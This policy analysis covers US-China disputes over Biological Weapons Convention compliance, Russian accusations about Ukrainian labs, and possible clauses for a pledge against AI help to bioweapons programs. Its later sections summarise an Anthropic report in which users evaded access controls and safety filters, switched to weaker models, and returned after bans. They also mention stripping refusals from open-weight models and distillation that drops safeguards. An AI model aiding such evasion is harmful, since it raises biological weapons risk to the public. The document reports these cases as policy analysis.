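The judgment is also less remarkable than it may sound, because any country with competent biologists and an internet connection could probably use publicly available tools in the same way. The department did not name a model, project or institution, or say whether it meant protein-design software, chatbots that summarize research, or something else. It also did not estimate how much faster or more dangerous the work would become.

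The sentence appears under the heading for conduct that gives rise to compliance concerns, although it describes a capability rather than conduct. Under the report's rules, the department does not issue findings about possible future breaches alone, so the sentence cannot support a finding by itself. The words "advance efforts related to BW applications" may imply that such efforts already exist, but the evidence for them is still the disputed toxin research.

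The public text does not establish that China uses AI in a biological weapons program, though a classified annex could contain more. Chinese military biologists probably use the same AI tools that their civilian colleagues use every day, but ordinary use in biology is different from use in a weapons program. A joint promise on AI would address something the department thinks China could do, while leaving both of the department's existing charges against China in place.

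### The firmer finding on Russia

The department's language on Russia is much stronger. In 2025 it assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and violates Articles I and II. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet program and kept developing it.

Part of the difference is that Moscow has admitted to the Soviet program, so Washington can ask what happened to known institutes. The 2025 edition names one, the Defense Ministry's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute at Sergiyev Posad, which worked on turning viruses into weapons in Soviet times. Renovations there cost many millions of dollars and continued in 2024. Moscow has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, and its yearly reports still say there is "nothing new to declare" about biodefense research.

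The public evidence on Russia is still incomplete. The department writes that the modernized buildings "could support" an offensive program, but they could also support a defensive one. Its conclusion that Russia can produce and deploy biological weapons must rest largely on intelligence that it has not released. In 2024, the United States was nevertheless confident enough in that conclusion to sanction three Russian government entities that it tied to chemical and biological weapons programs, along with four companies that supported them.

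The department gives North Korea the same grade as Russia. It reports only "concerns" about Iran, as it does about China, but adds that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes. China is the only one of the four countries that the department does not publicly accuse of having a current offensive program or intending to pursue one. Commentary that groups China with Russia as a proven violator misses this difference.

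### Consultations that China postponed or missed

According to The Washington Times, American and Chinese officials met every year from 2017 to 2019 to discuss compliance concerns. Because of the pandemic, they planned to meet by video conference in 2020. The newspaper reported that Chinese officials cited unspecified technical problems and failed to appear. The State Department later said that China had postponed the meeting for unspecified technical reasons.

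In 2021 the United States tried to arrange a new date. The two sides had a proposal for early 2022, but China cancelled again, and by the end of 2022 it had still not committed to a meeting. Although a technical fault could explain one missed video call, it does not explain why two years passed without a replacement.

China accepted some contact with the United States. At the BWC's Ninth Review Conference in late 2022, Chinese officials told US officials they were interested in strengthening the treaty, but did not substantively discuss China's own biological activities. In November 2023, the two governments discussed compliance during wider arms control talks in Washington. US officials also objected there to what they called false claims about US biological threat reduction work abroad.

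The 2025 edition records no bilateral meeting on China's BWC compliance in 2024. It mentions only an American statement that November at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which raised concerns about Chinese interest in toxins and drug-based agents. In the 2024 edition, the department had promised to pursue "substantive bilateral engagement" with China, but a year later it promised only to monitor and report.

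Missing a meeting does not breach the ban on weapons, and Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons for staying away while relations were poor. The talks would have given China a chance to explain the toxin research and the United States a chance to ask more specific questions. Their failure to take place also shows that a joint statement may not lead to regular consultations.

### How well the findings hold up

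Outsiders can check only a small part of the American case. Other BWC members can check whether China's annual filings mention an old program or military toxin research, but not the department's account of the laboratories behind those omissions, because the China assessment does not name the institutions or cite their publications. The assessment of Iran, by contrast, refers to open-source reports on research at military universities.

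The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted the department's 2020 report for offering little evidence and linked its release to the Trump administration's withdrawals from arms control agreements. It criticized the report in general and did not examine the biological findings on China. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* noted that further information behind the 2021 concern about military medical institutions remained classified. Neither organization showed the American findings to be wrong, but readers without a security clearance cannot check much of the case for themselves.

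The record of American intelligence gives some reason to trust its findings. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC in January 1984, eight years before Yeltsin confirmed that the program existed. The 1998 bombing in Sudan is a reason for caution. The findings on China are cautious and include doubts that press summaries tend to leave out.

The department has also kept these findings separate from the argument over COVID-19. It wrote in 2023 that unresolved questions about the pandemic's origin did not present a BWC compliance issue, and that intelligence agencies had judged that nobody developed the virus as a biological weapon. Some press coverage of the compliance reports still goes straight from toxin research to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which gives readers the impression that the two are part of the same case.

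China says it has never had a biological weapons program, and it objects to the compliance report itself. In April 2023, Global Times (2023), a Communist Party newspaper, reported that foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin had accused the United States of "making unfounded accusations" and "acting as a judge" of other countries while giving itself credit. China has also made serious accusations about American laboratories.

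Wang has a point about the judging, since the American government assesses its own conduct in the same report, and in the 2025 edition it found that it had complied with all its arms control obligations. But an unfair procedure can still produce correct findings, and his objection does not explain what the military institutions were doing with toxins or why China's yearly reports left the work out.

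The dispute over the old program is harder to resolve than the one over toxin research. The United States wants proof that China destroyed or converted its weapons. China would have no such proof if it never had the weapons, and if it did have them, providing the proof would mean admitting to decades of false denials. It could answer the charge about toxins without conceding anything about the past, by adding the research to its yearly report and stating its purpose.

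## Chinese and Russian accusations against the United States

China first accused the United States of biological warfare in 1952, during the Korean War and before the BWC existed. Its more recent accusations concern an army laboratory in Maryland and American-funded laboratories abroad. Since 2022 China has also supported Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine. The accusers usually cite something real, such as a former weapons base or a Pentagon contract, and then allege weapons work for which they have produced no good evidence.

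### The Korean War charges of 1952

In February 1952, North Korea and China said that American aircraft were dropping insects that carried plague, cholera and other diseases. The charge was plausible at the time because the United States had an offensive biological weapons program and had given Japanese scientists immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data on such weapons, which they had used in China during the Second World War.

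The two governments presented specimens, witness accounts and confessions by captured American airmen. An international commission of scientists under the British biochemist Joseph Needham accepted the charge in September 1952, but it relied mostly on material from Chinese and North Korean officials. The airmen retracted their confessions after their release and said their captors had coerced them. Defenders of the charge answer that the airmen risked punishment at home if they did not retract.

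The United States denied the accusations and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea refused, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for an investigation.

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published extracts from twelve Soviet documents about the affair. The Cold War International History Project in Washington then published English translations, with analyses by the historians Kathryn Weathersby and Milton Leitenberg. Most of the documents date from the spring of 1953, after Stalin's death. In them, Soviet officials describe how advisers helped North Korea prepare false sites of infection for foreign visitors. In May 1953, Moscow told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious". Mao replied that the campaign had been based on reports from Chinese commanders in Korea, and that it would now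 be hard to check those reports.

The documents' one weakness is that a researcher copied them by hand in a Russian archive and no photocopies are available. Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, who argued in a 1998 book that the United States did use biological weapons in Korea, doubted them. But the documents are consistent with the account of Wu Zhili, who headed the medical service of the Chinese forces in Korea. In a memoir published in 2013, he called the whole affair a false alarm.

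Wu's account and Mao's reply suggest that Chinese commanders may at first have made an honest mistake, which officials then defended with invented evidence. The Chinese government has never withdrawn the charge.

### Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick in Maryland was the center of the American offensive program until 1969, and the army's main biodefense laboratory is now there. In March 2020, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought COVID-19 to Wuhan. Chinese officials later demanded that the United States open Fort Detrick to investigators. In August 2021, China's ambassador in Geneva asked the World Health Organization to investigate the base, and Global Times promoted a petition that it said had 25 million signatures.

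The campaign relied on a real safety failure. In July 2019, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted the laboratory's work on the most dangerous pathogens, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated wastewater. Some of the work resumed that November. Chinese officials treated the timing of the halt as suspicious because the first known COVID-19 cases appeared in Wuhan soon afterwards.

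No public evidence shows that the laboratory had the virus before the pandemic or that anyone there caught it. Faulty wastewater treatment is not evidence of weapons work either, even at a base that once made weapons. The campaign intensified in the summer of 2021, while American intelligence agencies were examining whether the virus could have escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, so it was probably in part a response to that inquiry.

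### Beijing's claims about laboratories in other countries

On 8 March 2022, Zhao said that the Pentagon controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries. He also spoke of 26 laboratories and related facilities in Ukraine and attributed his information to American data. He called on the United States to give a full account of its biological activities at home and abroad and to accept multilateral verification.

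The United States funds biological work in many countries, so the dispute is about what "controlled" means. The US government said it "does not own or operate any chemical or biological laboratories in Ukraine". The Western Journal's *Tulsi Gabbard Launches Investigation on 120 US-Funded Biolabs* (2026), an article on a partisan American site, correctly points out that this does not deny funding them. The narrow wording made the denial easy to attack. But the government had not hidden the program in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine* (2022) found descriptions of it on the US embassy's website, in annual budget requests and in records of congressional hearings.

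Outside experts have visited at least one of the foreign laboratories. In November 2018, Georgia invited them to the Lugar Center near Tbilisi, which the United States had built and Russia had accused of weapons research. Twenty-two experts from 17 countries took part and reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. A short visit on the host's terms cannot rule out weapons research entirely, but Russia and China have not offered even that much access to the military institutes that concern the United States.

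### What the laboratories in Ukraine were

The laboratories took part in Cooperative Threat Reduction, an American program that began in 1991 to secure or destroy the weapons left by the Soviet Union. The U.S. Department of War's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* describes work with allies on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers across the former Soviet states, including Russia. On the biological side, the Soviet collapse had left behind collections of dangerous germs, poorly secured buildings and scientists whom other governments might want to hire.

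In 2005, the Pentagon and Ukraine's Health Ministry agreed to cooperate on preventing the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could help someone make biological weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the work ranged from laboratory security to disease surveillance and pandemic response. The Pentagon said in 2022 that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 and supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. Different definitions of a laboratory probably explain much of the gap between 46 and the 26 Zhao cited.

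Some of these sites handled dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must do to diagnose anthrax or tularemia. In March 2022, the American diplomat Victoria Nuland told senators that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she worried Russian forces might seize them. Chinese and Russian officials presented her answer as a confession, although she had not mentioned weapons.

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the laboratories served biodefense and public health. Even the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US National Intelligence Investigating Over 120 US-Funded Biolabs Abroad* (2026), quotes her as saying that the United States "does not assess that Ukraine is pursuing biological or nuclear weapons".

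### Russia's evidence

Russia began accusing the United States and Ukraine of running secret weapons laboratories soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Lederer (2022) reported that independent scientists and Ukrainian and American officials disputed the charge.

The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022), a working paper for the BWC's members, contains the most specific version of the accusation. It cites documents that Russia said it had obtained, mainly a Ukrainian Health Ministry report on a December 2018 inspection of the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa. According to Russia, the inspectors counted 654 strains in the institute's national collection, including 422 of cholera and 189 of tularemia. The institute reportedly had no records of the strains' condition and could not show why it needed so many tubes of the same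 ones. It had reportedly carried out only three research studies that year, one of which used live cultures from the collection. Russia concluded that the collection was too large for peaceful purposes and therefore breached Article I.

If Russia describes it accurately, the report is good evidence only of poor record-keeping. Quantity matters under the general purpose criterion, but a count of strains or tubes does not show how much material there was. The working paper does not allege that the institute grew germs in bulk, and it identifies no weapon or means of delivery. It also traces part of the collection to an ordinary source, the defunct company Bioprom, whose strains were used to make diagnostic and immunological products.

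Russia's paper also contains careless errors. It dates the inspection report to February 2018, ten months before the inspection. It describes a project called TAP-6 as a study of swine fever on one page and of glanders, a disease mainly of horses, on another. Russia also asks about "more than two thousand" stored items, but its figures reach that total only if strains and storage units are added together, which may count the same material twice.

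Russia's other main argument concerns the program's choice of diseases. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the program, gave possible weapons agents such as anthrax, tularemia and Crimean-Congo fever priority over measles and rubella, which were a more urgent problem for Ukrainian public health. It also funded a project on glanders, which Russia says had never occurred in Ukraine. The program existed to prevent the spread of weapons agents, so its managers had good reason to concentrate on them, although the same choices would look odd in a general health program.

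Russia also treats the involvement of American military medical institutes and Ukraine's Defense Ministry as a sign of hostile intent. The State Department makes a similar inference about Chinese military medical institutions. In both cases, military involvement is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show what the work is for.

### The Article V meeting

On 29 June 2022, Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V. Members had held only one before, in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*, 75 members met to discuss Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had released a crop pest, but they could not establish a direct causal link between the flight and the infestation. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports in *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* that the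 United States called the charge "outrageous".

The meeting on Ukraine opened on 26 August and continued from 5 to 9 September. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating members. They met in private and kept no summary records, but any member could ask for its documents to be posted on the treaty's website. China was one of four countries that provided a vice-chair.

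Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States replied that day and the next. Besides asking about the Odesa collection, Russia asked about American-financed projects under the 2005 agreement in its Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022). The American delegation answered that Article X encourages this kind of cooperation. According to the Arms Control Association, the delegation added that Russia had been a founding partner in Cooperative Threat Reduction and had benefited from similar biological work.

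Forty-two members then made statements, some on behalf of groups such as the European Union, but they reached no consensus on the outcome. The final report records that members welcomed the efforts of all three governments to clarify their positions, and it does not say whether anyone broke the treaty. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) attributes the inconclusive result to disagreement over whether the allegations had merit.

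The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* reported that eight other states gave Russia limited support, while more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. No state other than Russia formally accused the United States or Ukraine of a violation. Kenneth Ward, the US special representative, later argued in *Right of Reply* (2022) that Russia had never meant to consult seriously, because its delegation was already circulating a draft joint statement on the first day.

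### The complaint to the Security Council

Russia then sent the Security Council a complaint under Article VI on 24 October 2022. No member had used the article before. Lederer reports that the Russian dossier was 310 pages long. According to *Ukraine* (2022) by Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work, Russia wanted a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. All 15 Council members would have sat on it, including Russia and the United States.

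The UN's disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, as UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* reported. But it also said that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, so its statement was not based on an inspection of the laboratories.

The Council voted on the draft on 2 November. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). A resolution needs nine votes in favor, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

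The abstaining members gave different reasons. Norway's delegate said the annexes contained mostly Russian "assertions, interpretations and conclusions", and objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico said that Russia had not supplied the evidence that Article VI requires, and that no commission could complete the investigation in 28 days. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI, which the Council had never applied. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation, but also said that a conclusive judgment on Ukraine's biological programs would need further assessment by relevant institutions. India and Brazil called for a binding verification protocol.

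Both procedures ended without an official finding. Russia failed to persuade most other members, but no independent body examined the laboratories and cleared them, so Moscow can continue to say that its questions are still open.

### Why China supports Russia's case

China began supporting Russia's position before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 7 October 2021, the two countries' foreign ministers issued their first joint statement on strengthening the BWC, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 4 February 2022, twenty days before the invasion, Xi and Putin met in Beijing and released a wide-ranging statement. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing for the Geneva meeting, notes that the statement expressed concern about American compliance with the convention. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* begins its account of the 2022 dispute with the Beijing meeting.

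In October 2022, China joined Russia and six other states in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022). Chinese diplomats were more cautious at the Council. Ambassador Geng Shuang said that Russia had asked reasonable questions, that some remained unanswered and that a fair investigation could resolve them, but he did not say that the laboratories had made weapons. This position let China support Russia and embarrass the United States without having to prove the accusations.

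China's foreign ministry calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft verification protocol in 2001. Each time Washington dismisses a request for an investigation, Beijing can present the United States as the main obstacle to one. The accusations also help China answer the State Department's findings about its old weapons program and its toxin research, because they let Beijing accuse the United States in return.

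The vote carried little risk for China. An investigation of American activity in Ukraine might have encouraged others to seek one in China, but Beijing could have vetoed it. The proposed commission would also have included a Chinese member.

### American statements about the laboratories in 2026

*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Moscow called Trump's proposal for AI verification of the treaty "brilliant". But in January 2026 the Russian diplomat Oleg Postnikov again demanded answers about American military biology in Ukraine, according to Lenta.ru's *США проведут расследование деятельности биолабораторий на Украине* (2026).

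That May, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a review of more than 120 foreign laboratories that had received American money, over 40 of them in Ukraine. She published material from the review on 12 June. In her office's release *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused Biden administration officials of lying about the laboratories' existence and said that some had done gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits and can make a pathogen more dangerous. She did not say that any of the laboratories had worked on weapons.

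The published evidence was thin. Hernandez (2026), in *Outgoing intel chief says US funded over 120 biolabs*, found that the evidence identified only four laboratories, all in Ukraine. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter by biodefense scholars, described four slides, including a badly inaccurate map and a draft memo with unresolved comments. None of the slides came from a finished intelligence report, and the newsletter traced two of them to a Russian disinformation briefing. Online.ua's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry rejects Gabbard's baseless accusations about "biolabs"* reports that the map put Kyiv in the wrong place and showed Zakarpattia, a region, as a city.

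Gabbard's complaint about secrecy also fits poorly with the public record of the program in Ukraine. She may have had a stronger case about sites elsewhere, or about how closely the government supervised them, but the four slides could not prove it.

Her release was still useful to Moscow. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), Russia's Defense Ministry on 19 June called the material further evidence that Ukraine had violated the BWC. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, included no reply from Ukraine and did not mention the problems with the slides. Gabbard had not drawn the ministry's conclusion, but the ministry could now cite an American intelligence chief who accused her own government of a cover-up, and American diplomats will find it harder to dismiss the whole subject as disinformation.

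After the release, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told journalists that neither Washington nor Kyiv had answered Russia's questions, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. On 20 October, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the laboratories "could" have developed components of biological weapons with Pentagon support, according to Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине* (2026). As of December 2026, no known American publication from Gabbard's review had identified the remaining laboratories or alleged weapons work at any of them.

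## What a promise not to use AI for biological weapons would cover

The United States and China each suspect the other of hiding weapons work behind medical research, so a vaguely worded promise about AI would probably start new disputes. Neither government has published a draft, so negotiators would have to work from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the few understandings the two governments have reached on AI, and test their wording on cases where peaceful and hostile work look alike.

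### What counts as AI assistance

Someone gives AI assistance to a state biological weapons program when they train, adapt, supply or run an AI system for work they know is meant to give a government biological or toxin weapons. The work can be anything from early research to production, and it also includes planning an attack or hiding the program.

The definition covers every kind of AI system because a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that combining general AI systems with specialized biological tools may create capabilities that are hard to detect by testing either one alone.

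The promise should also cover routine office work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several users who worked on conventional weapons. One, whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defense manufacturer, had the company's model Claude draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Another used Claude to find intermediaries who could get European goods to Russian buyers despite trade controls. A biological weapons program also needs proposals and suppliers, so help with them should count even if the model never answers a question about biology.

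The State Department's definition of a biological weapons program requires the approval of a country's leaders. A pledge that used this definition would exempt an army institute that began weapons work on its own initiative. A safer pledge would cover any program that a government runs, pays for or knowingly shelters.

Requiring knowledge protects companies that sell general software to customers whose plans they could not have known. It should not excuse a government that hides a program's purpose from its own scientists, so the test for a government is what the people directing the program know. Anthropic notes that Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons organization, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

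In his CEPA essay, Lewis suggested a commitment not to do research that uses AI to develop "advanced" biological weapons. Including research is useful because Article I does not list it among the banned acts. The word "advanced" is a mistake, because a government could use AI to improve a weapon based on an old agent such as anthrax and claim the promise did not apply.

### Four clauses and what each would add

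A joint text could contain four clauses:

1. Both governments affirm that Article I of the BWC applies to agents and toxins that anyone designs, alters or selects with AI.
2. Each government will not train, adapt or use AI for research, development, production or planning in a biological weapons program. This does not limit its other duties under the BWC.
3. Each government will not supply AI models, data, computing power or advice to another state's biological weapons program.
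4. Each government will take measures to stop developers and other companies under its jurisdiction from knowingly helping such a program.

Affirming Article I would add almost nothing in law, since the article already covers agents of any origin. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the treaty rests on outdated assumptions, including that human innovation drives weapons development. Those assumptions fit the 1970s, but the treaty's wording is broader than what its drafters assumed. His stronger complaint is that the treaty lacks provisions for inquiries and verification, which an affirmation would not supply.

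The affirmation could still settle two smaller points by stating that a digital design made for a hostile purpose counts as developing a weapon, even if nobody has produced the agent, and by mentioning targets other than people. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. Treaty lawyers in the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry would have to agree on the language, but no laboratory or company would have to change anything.

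The promise on weapons work goes slightly beyond Article I by including research and planning. It has to refer to AI "in a biological weapons program" rather than AI work "relating to biological weapons", because the broader phrase would also cover vaccine research and the AI system Trump proposed for verifying the BWC, which Fluegel discusses. The sentence about other duties also matters, because without it someone could argue that weapons work without AI was acceptable.

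If neither government has a biological weapons program, this promise would not stop any work, but defense officials would still have to find out how their biodefense laboratories use AI and record why. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the foreign ministry, so a promise from the two presidents would carry more weight than one from their diplomats.

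The ban on helping other states builds on Article III, which already forbids assistance. It adds a list of things that count as assistance, including model files and rented computing power. Export control officials would have to apply the ban, and American officials already try to control remote computing. The Straits Times reported that the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers can rent. Those rules apply to Chinese customers in general, but to apply a rule about weapons programs, officials would first have to identify the program.

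A promise not to help any offensive biological weapons program would be politically difficult because of Russia. The United States says that Russia has such a program, and China has supported Russia's accusations against American laboratories. China could make the promise without accepting the American finding, but the United States could cite the promise whenever a Chinese model turned up in a Russian military institute.

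That could easily happen without any decision by Beijing. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests to Claude from an IT operator handling data from a Russian defense agency. The requests did not concern biology, and Anthropic is accusing a competitor. If the account is right, the operator chose a Chinese model but was actually using an American one.

The duty to restrain companies would require the most work. Article IV already obliges members to prevent banned activities within their jurisdiction, but governments have not agreed on what it requires of AI developers. In China, the industry ministry and the internet regulator would probably have to issue instructions. In the United States, the Commerce Department or Congress would have to act.

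Some of the same measures could also be useful in the talks on private groups. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said in September that future discussions could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common safety guidelines so that terrorists cannot switch to whichever country's models are least restrictive. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same expert dialogue, suggests both countries start with parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs and build trust "through practice rather than declaration".

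Those safeguards would do little to stop a government that runs its own models. It is also unclear whether the clause would require a company to refuse to help its own defense ministry. Neither government is likely to want its companies judging classified work, so negotiators might limit the duty to foreign programs. The promise on weapons work would then be the only restraint on a government's use of its own companies.

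### What Anthropic's biological cases reveal about intent

All four clauses depend on the purpose of the work, and Anthropic's threat report shows how hard it is for a supplier to determine that purpose. The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic found that the users had evaded its controls on access from countries it does not serve. It does not name the countries or institutions, or claim that the scientists intended harm. The cases are therefore not evidence against China or any other particular government.

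In May 2026, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

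Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used weaker models. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

The filters did not stop the third project. A customer of another reseller used Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, which is a normal step in medical research. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what the gene does.

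The last two projects were part of state-supported research on venoms and toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules to look for painkillers and other drugs, but the collection also included starting points for paralytic substances. The other researcher redesigned toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in quarterly progress reports.

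Each project could have been ordinary medicine. Anthropic's suspicions came largely from circumstances such as the military institute, the disguised accounts and the vague reports. The disguised accounts are weak evidence because Anthropic blocks users in these countries, so a scientist there who wanted to use Claude for a harmless vaccine project would also have to disguise their account. The vague reports are harder to explain, though researchers sometimes conceal results from competitors.

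A broader search supports this caution. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also concludes that developers should offer advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users whose activity they can monitor. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also admits that its filters let much of the toxin work through, which reflects poorly on its products.

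Press coverage made the cases sound more certain than they were. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls them "potential plots", but Anthropic could not tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told the newspaper it was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

Nathan Paxton, a biosecurity specialist, argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, and that a state's intent forms outside the laboratory. It depends on what leaders want, such as security, prestige or the survival of their regime, and it can change when those goals change. A presidential promise therefore addresses the leaders who would decide to have a weapons program, and records of what scientists ask a chatbot are a poor test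 of whether those leaders keep it.

### Four hard cases

In the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, leaders agreed on a principle without working out examples. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions humans must make, and he complained about the lack of concrete scenarios. A biological pledge would need such scenarios even more, because most of the work it concerns is lawful.

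#### A biodefense laboratory that models threats

Suppose a government laboratory uses AI to predict how a dangerous pathogen might change, so that it can prepare a vaccine. The BWC allows this, and the pledge should too. But the predictions would also interest a weapons designer.

The quantity of a physical agent can help outsiders judge its purpose. The number of copies of a computer file cannot, because one copy is enough for either peaceful or hostile use. The general purpose criterion still applies, but it is weaker in practice as a result.

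Negotiators could ban the use of AI to design new threats, even for defense. That rule would be clearer, but it would probably stop work that both militaries consider necessary. A more realistic rule would require a written statement of the project's defensive purpose before it begins, and senior approval before anyone makes an agent predicted by AI.

#### A military hospital that designs proteins

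Hospitals have good reasons to look for new painkillers and antidotes, which soldiers also need. The pledge would not cover this work unless someone intended the result for a weapon, though Goldsmith notes that pharmaceutical and medical research can hide weapons development.

The hospital might also begin with a medical project and later pass the results to a weapons team. The original research would remain lawful, but the transfer and all later AI work for the weapons team would break the promise. A rule based only on a project's first stated purpose would not cover the transfer or the later work.

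#### An open-weight model that another state's program downloads

A developer in the United States or China might publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a third state's weapons program might then use it. The third state would be violating the BWC if it is a member. The developer would not have given AI assistance under the definition above, because it did not know the program would use the model. If it found out and then provided custom versions or technical support, that would count as assistance. Neither the developer nor its government could take back the copy already downloaded.

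Safeguards inside the model offer limited protection. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. That difference matters a great deal when amateurs seek such help, but a government with skilled engineers could remove the refusals from either country's open models.

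Responsibility is even harder to assign when developers train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says its research found that the new model can gain dangerous biological capabilities even if the answers contain little biology, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. A company that never made its own model downloadable could therefore be the source of a dangerous capability in a model that anyone can download.

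A stricter clause could require developers to test what a skilled team could do with a model before publishing it. Both governments would probably resist, because several leading Chinese developers compete by publishing their models and Trump opposes international rules that would slow American developers.

#### A general chatbot that answers a state scientist

If a scientist in a weapons program gets help from a foreign company's chatbot, the scientist's government breaks its promise. The company does not knowingly assist the program if it mistakes the question for ordinary research, and the company's government has not failed in its obligations if it requires reasonable precautions.

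The chikungunya case shows why the duty should require effort rather than a guaranteed result. Anthropic blocked the original request, investigated, banned the accounts and told the authorities, but the operator still returned. A government that promised to prevent all such access would be in breach within days. But a company that knew it was serving a weapons program and kept the account open should count as a supplier to that program.

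### The treaty already forbids this

Much of the case that a new pledge would be redundant comes from Lewis, who points out that the BWC already restricts the development of biological weapons and that AI is not itself a weapon. He thinks the world may never need an agreement specifically about AI. A redundant pledge could also do harm if it led people to think that the general ban had not covered AI, or that every new technology needed its own ban.

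The objection holds for the affirmation of Article I and largely holds for the promise on weapons work. The possible harm is manageable, because two members cannot narrow a treaty that binds 189, and a sentence preserving their existing duties would make this clear. The objection is weaker against the clauses on other states and companies. The duties in Articles III and IV are too broad for an export official to determine whether renting out computing power counts as assistance, or for a developer to know what precautions to take.

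Paxton gives a different reason to mention AI, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival's actions and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and executives talk about keeping a lead in AI and denying its benefits to China. Paxton thinks this talk could also change how Beijing judges American intentions on biological weapons, and a general reaffirmation of the BWC would not address that fear.

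He offers this as a possibility and does not show that Chinese leaders have reached such a judgment. China's accusations about American laboratories also began long before the current competition over AI. His argument supports a specific promise about AI, but it does not show that Beijing would believe one.

### Signing could seem to vouch for the other side

The State Department doubts that China has fully accounted for its old weapons program and has concerns about its military toxin research. If an American president signed a joint promise, Beijing could present the signature as proof that Washington no longer believed its own findings. China has called for investigations of American laboratories for years, so Washington could use China's signature in the same way.

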